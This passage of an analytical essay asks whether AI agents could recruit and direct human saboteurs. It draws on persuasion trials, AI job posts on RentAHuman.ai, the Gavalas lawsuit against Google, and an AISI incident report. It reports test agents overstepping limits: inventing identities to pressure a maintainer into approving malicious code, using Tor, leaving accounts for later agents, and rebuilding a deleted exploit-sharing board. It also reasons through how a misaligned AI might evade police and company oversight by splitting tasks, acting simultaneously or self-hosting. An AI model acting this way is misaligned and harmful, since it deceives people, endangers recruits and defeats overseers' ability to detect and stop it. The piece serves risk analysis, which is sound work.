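Much of this advantage seems to come from how fast the AI writes. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A recruit on Telegram may not read 300-word messages, and if they arrived instantly he might guess that he was talking to software. Agreeing with a policy or giving to a children's charity is also very different from agreeing to burn down a warehouse, and no published trial has tested whether AI is better than a human handler at getting someone to do that.

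An AI's persuasiveness may matter less than the number of conversations it can hold. The chats in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes, so a person working back to back could hold about 34 in an eight-hour day. An AI with enough computing power could hold thousands at once, in whatever languages the recruits spoke.

States have already automated the start of recruitment. *VIPs This Way Please* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes a Telegram bot that collects information from people who want to work for Iranian intelligence and vets them before a human handler makes contact. This lets handlers deal with more people and keeps their accounts hidden. After platforms took down the first version, the operators relaunched it under almost the same name, with channels in Hebrew, English and Arabic, but Telegram removed that too. RFE/RL (2025), the American-funded broadcaster,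 describes a video in the name of Russian military intelligence that directs viewers to a similar bot.

A simple bot can ask for a name and an address, but an AI could also do the later work that humans still do, such as reassuring a nervous courier or impersonating an official. According to the SSU, Russian operatives who pose as Ukrainian security officers use the customer databases of online shops, then call or message each target. An AI could contact everyone in the database this way.

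It isn't clear, however, that a shortage of handlers limits Russia. Its recruiters already post thousands of adverts a day and seem to find plenty of recruits, many of them incompetent. If they write to more people, more people will also report them to the authorities. An AI would gain most by using the extra time to choose its recruits carefully and supervise them closely, as the KGB's textbooks recommended, rather than by posting more adverts.

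### Errands for $25

An AI can also hire people openly. On RentAHuman.ai, a website launched in February 2026, AI agents advertise jobs for humans. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 job posts publicly visible on 20 February. Software had submitted 99 of them directly, without anyone filling in a form on the website.

An automated job post doesn't prove that an AI was acting by itself. A person can write a program to submit posts, or tell an AI what to ask for and approve each one. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, which suggests automation, but a simple script could have done that without an AI.

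The median price was $25 per worker, and each post drew a median of 29 applicants. Few of them got work. The study's figures are inconsistent, but by any of them the posters had filled less than 3% of the 12,049 places offered. One researcher followed an Instagram page as a post requested and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Russian handlers treat their recruits in much the same way.

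Only 14 posts needed someone to be in a particular place. One AI agent asked for a person to deliver an item to a named man in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar describe this as a complete pipeline from software to the physical world. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes what appears to be the same post, in which the agent asked for a cold Pepsi to be delivered to its own user.

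Some posts came closer to what a foreign intelligence service might want. An account called "Claude" offered $10 for geotagged photographs of a glacier, and another post asked someone to find and approach a named person in San Francisco. Workers could not reliably tell who was asking. The site's data listed the poster as human in 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels.

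Mehta and Deshkumar then tested seven simple screening rules, such as looking for requests to continue the conversation on another app. The rules flagged 52 posts, only one of them wrongly. But the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same posts, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. A careful poster could also rephrase a request to avoid detection. Screening should make it harder to hire an arsonist on such sites, but it would have trouble with a request to photograph a railway bridge, because many people have innocent reasons to want that.

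For simple tasks, then, an AI would not need a state's budget. It would need some money, either its user's or its own. Krook mentions an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during its training without being asked. A state's equipment and trained helpers would be much harder to replace. One post on RentAHuman, written as if by an AI, began "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell. It attracted 31 applicants, but it asked only for a design, not a working robot. An AI would struggle to use an errand site to find drones or a haulage manager like those behind Operation Spiderweb. AI coaching doesn't yet make up for the lack of trained helpers, since in trials it has helped novices more with planning than with manual work.

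### Jobs for innocent people

Krook argues that an AI could arrange a crime for which nobody is guilty. Serious crimes generally require both an act and a guilty mind. An AI could divide its plan into small jobs that are each legal, such as renting a storage unit or buying tickets to a match, and give each job to a different person. None of them would know about the plan, so none would have criminal intent.

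When a human planner gets a worker to commit a crime unknowingly, English law treats the worker as an "innocent agent" and the planner as the one who committed the crime. In an old case that Krook cites, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. If an AI takes Saunders's place, there is nobody to convict, because the law treats an AI as property and not as someone who can form an intention. Its user may have asked only for something lawful, and its developer may not have foreseen the crime.

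The gap is narrower when a person asked the AI to commit the crime. That person is guilty, and Krook points out that prosecutors could use the chat logs as evidence. Workers who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid asking may be guilty too. Krook proposes closing more of the gap by making users and workers strictly liable for certain commonly known risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

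Splitting up the work would protect the AI's workers from prison, but it might make the AI easier to find. Someone who has knowingly set fire to a building has reasons to delete his messages and say nothing, while someone who thinks she rented a storage unit for a small business will probably show police the whole conversation. Splitting up the work also involves more people, any of whom could fail.

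Krook notes that when investigators can't trace the AI's user, the worker may be the only person they can identify, which gives them a strong incentive to find a way to charge him. This could lead to many arrests without bringing investigators any closer to the AI.

### The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas

The closest thing to a known case of an AI sending someone on a dangerous mission is an allegation in a lawsuit. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), the complaint says that Google's chatbot Gemini had taken the role of Jonathan's wife. On 29 September 2025 it allegedly sent him to a storage area near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. He went there with knives, but no truck came. The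 complaint says the chatbot sent him on further missions over the next few days, and he died by suicide on 2 October.

No court has tested any of this yet. Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* reports that the complaint doesn't include full transcripts, and that Google described the conversation as fantasy role-playing. Google also says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Google had not filed a formal response by April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026).

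If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas would meet the definition of an AI-directed operative, although "victim" describes him better. He was going through a divorce, and his family's lawyers say he could no longer reliably tell what was real. The case is a serious warning about what chatbots can do to people in distress, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could direct people who burn cars for money.

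It also shows that a willing person can achieve little for an incompetent organiser. The companies and addresses in the alleged instructions were real, but the truck seems to have existed only in the conversation, so Gavalas would have had nothing to intercept however carefully he followed his instructions. He was using a model from 2025. Today's agents are better at checking facts, and one of them might make sure a truck exists before sending someone to meet it.

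### Test agents that contacted real people

In July 2026 AI agents approached real people without being told to. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records ten runs in which agents went beyond the task, taking 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

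AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended. It is also unclear how far the agent understood that the people were real. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind such incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more struck that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen useful but unauthorised routes.

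Both points are reasonable, and Hobbhahn's matters more here. An AI with no grand plan of its own may start recruiting people simply because it has a difficult task and someone stands in the way or could help. None of the agents asked anyone to do anything physical, but an agent that will invent a colleague to get code approved might also pay a stranger to press a button in a locked room.

The incident is also a reason to be cautious about the persuasion results. People in the experiments had agreed to a conversation and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The maintainer was an expert with a routine for checking code from strangers. Most people who get an odd offer on Telegram have no such routine, but they may have been warned about these offers at school.

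The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July because an agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, an option no European police force has against Russian military intelligence.

### What a seized phone could cost

One view is that an AI would be even harder to stop than Russia. Police can't jail it. Krook doubts that anyone could usefully punish it, because a user can replace a banned copy by opening a new chat, and banning the whole model would also remove copies that had done nothing wrong. The arrest of one recruit would barely hinder it, since it could be talking to a thousand others.

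The opposing view is that Russia can tolerate losing recruits mainly because it can tolerate everyone knowing what they were doing. It has continued the sabotage despite the expulsions, and publicity sometimes helps it, because the attacks are often "simply aimed at causing chaos and unease", as The Observer put it (quoted in The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs*).

Iran goes further and advertises for recruits. *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026), by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, says that Iran's intelligence ministry used to hide behind a supposedly independent group of hackers called Handala, but now uses the name openly to increase the psychological effect. In April 2026 a channel using that name published a video of a burning car, which it said belonged to a senior Israeli security officer. The video included a link to apply for similar work.

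An AI that wanted to frighten or extort people could also gain from publicity. But a misaligned AI would more probably want something practical, and want its developers not to notice. It would gain nothing from a failed attempt, and the recruit's phone might hold the account that gave him orders and a record of how he was paid. That evidence might lead investigators to a company that can switch the AI off, whereas the evidence against a Russian officer's recruit usually leads to someone in Moscow whom nobody can arrest.

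Governments would probably also react much more strongly to sabotage ordered by an AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale from 0 to 5 for signs that people are losing control of an AI. Recruiting human help without authorisation falls under one of its seven indicators. An AI that secretly hired a saboteur would also meet the indicator for deception and probably the one for manipulation. Three indicators in one case are typical of level 4, the second highest. Governments have not adopted this scale, but it's hard to imagine them treating the first proven case like another Russian arson attack.

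Police would first have to realise that an AI was giving the orders. Low-level agents often don't know whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service, a German security source told OCCRP, and long chains of middlemen make it difficult to say who recruited them. Police who find Telegram messages on an arsonist's phone in Warsaw will suspect Moscow. An AI that used the same methods might therefore keep operating after several arrests because police blamed Russia. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that seizing one phone would be enough to stop it.

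### Twenty recruits on the same day

An AI that can manage many people at once could also respond to the risk of exposure by having them all act at the same time. The formula for campaign-ending exposure assumes that attempts happen one after another, so an early failure can prevent later ones. If 20 recruits act on the same day, the police can't use the first failure to stop the other 19.

But the more people know about a plan, the more likely it is that one of them talks beforehand. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance of at least one success when each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and each recruit has a small, independent chance of talking to the police in advance. It assumes that a state loses only the recruit who talks, whereas an AI's whole operation is exposed.

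| Recruits | State, 5% chance that each talks | AI, 1% chance that each talks | AI, 5% chance that each talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| 20 | 62% | 52% | 23% |
| 40 | 86% | 58% | 11% |
| 100 | 99% | 36% | Under 1% |

More recruits always help a state, but they help an AI only up to a point, about 35 recruits if each has a 1% chance of talking and 13 or 14 if each has a 5% chance. Recruiting beyond that point would hurt an operation of this kind, even though an AI could handle thousands of people. This result assumes that police can get from one recruit to all the others, and whether they can depends on where the AI is running.

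### Where the AI runs and who protects it

Exposure should disrupt an AI's plans most when the AI runs on a company's monitored service. The company can read the conversations if it keeps them, so investigators could trace one recruit's phone to an account and use the account to find every other recruit. In principle, the company could also spot the plan before anyone acted.

In practice, companies often notice late or do too little. According to the complaint in the Gavalas case, his account triggered 38 warnings about sensitive content in five weeks, and Google never restricted it. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, reports that his family's lawyer doesn't know whether human reviewers ever saw the most alarming conversations. O'Brien also reports that OpenAI banned a Canadian user after identifying her account for furthering violence. She got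 round the ban with a second account, and months later she killed eight people. Even when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, nobody noticed for at least several days, and sometimes for weeks or months, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

Those failures make early discovery less likely, but they matter less once police bring the company a recruit's phone, because the company then knows which account to look at. It can close the account or withdraw the model. If the model has the harmful aim, closing one account may leave other copies free to continue. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions behind, and later agents found and used them. Scientific American reports that after OpenAI deleted a message board its agents had been using to share exploits and passwords, the agents rebuilt it by another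 method and carried on. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use would be very expensive, but proof that it had hired saboteurs would be a good reason to do it.

An AI on its own hardware has no company reading its messages. The phone would still lead police to a messaging account and some payments, but they would also have to find the machines. If the AI had copies at several sites with nothing in common, it could lose one and continue, much as Russia can after losing an organiser. The last two columns of the table would be too pessimistic for such an AI. But it would depend on its hosts, who could also talk to the police.

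This situation may become more common even if no AI escapes. Transformer warns that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may soon match the abilities of the models in these incidents, without any safeguards. Someone could start an agent and then forget about it while it kept running. Krook borrows a comparison of such agents to space junk. If police traced one to a rented server, they could turn it off, but they might never learn who had started it or what else it had arranged.

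When an ordinary criminal is behind the AI, using it as a handler might be riskier for him than using a human. A middleman may forget what his boss said, while a commercial chatbot's logs could contain every instruction, and Krook cites a US case to show that courts can order those logs to be preserved.

For a state, an AI handler has hardly any of these drawbacks. Russia or Iran could run an open-weight model on its own computers. If German police traced a phone seized in Berlin to a machine in Moscow or Tehran, they could no more seize that machine than arrest an officer there. The state would supply the money, equipment, trained people and safe territory, while the AI would deal patiently with recruits in different languages. Mitchell thinks the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm, and Iran's recruiting bot is already a step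 toward that.

Even so, an AI handler wouldn't remove the other limits on Russia's sabotage. Its recruits would still be mostly unskilled, repair crews would still restore the power, and Moscow would still have to decide how much risk of war with NATO to accept. Using AI only to recruit more of the same kind of people for the same kinds of jobs would probably lead to more fires and more arrests.
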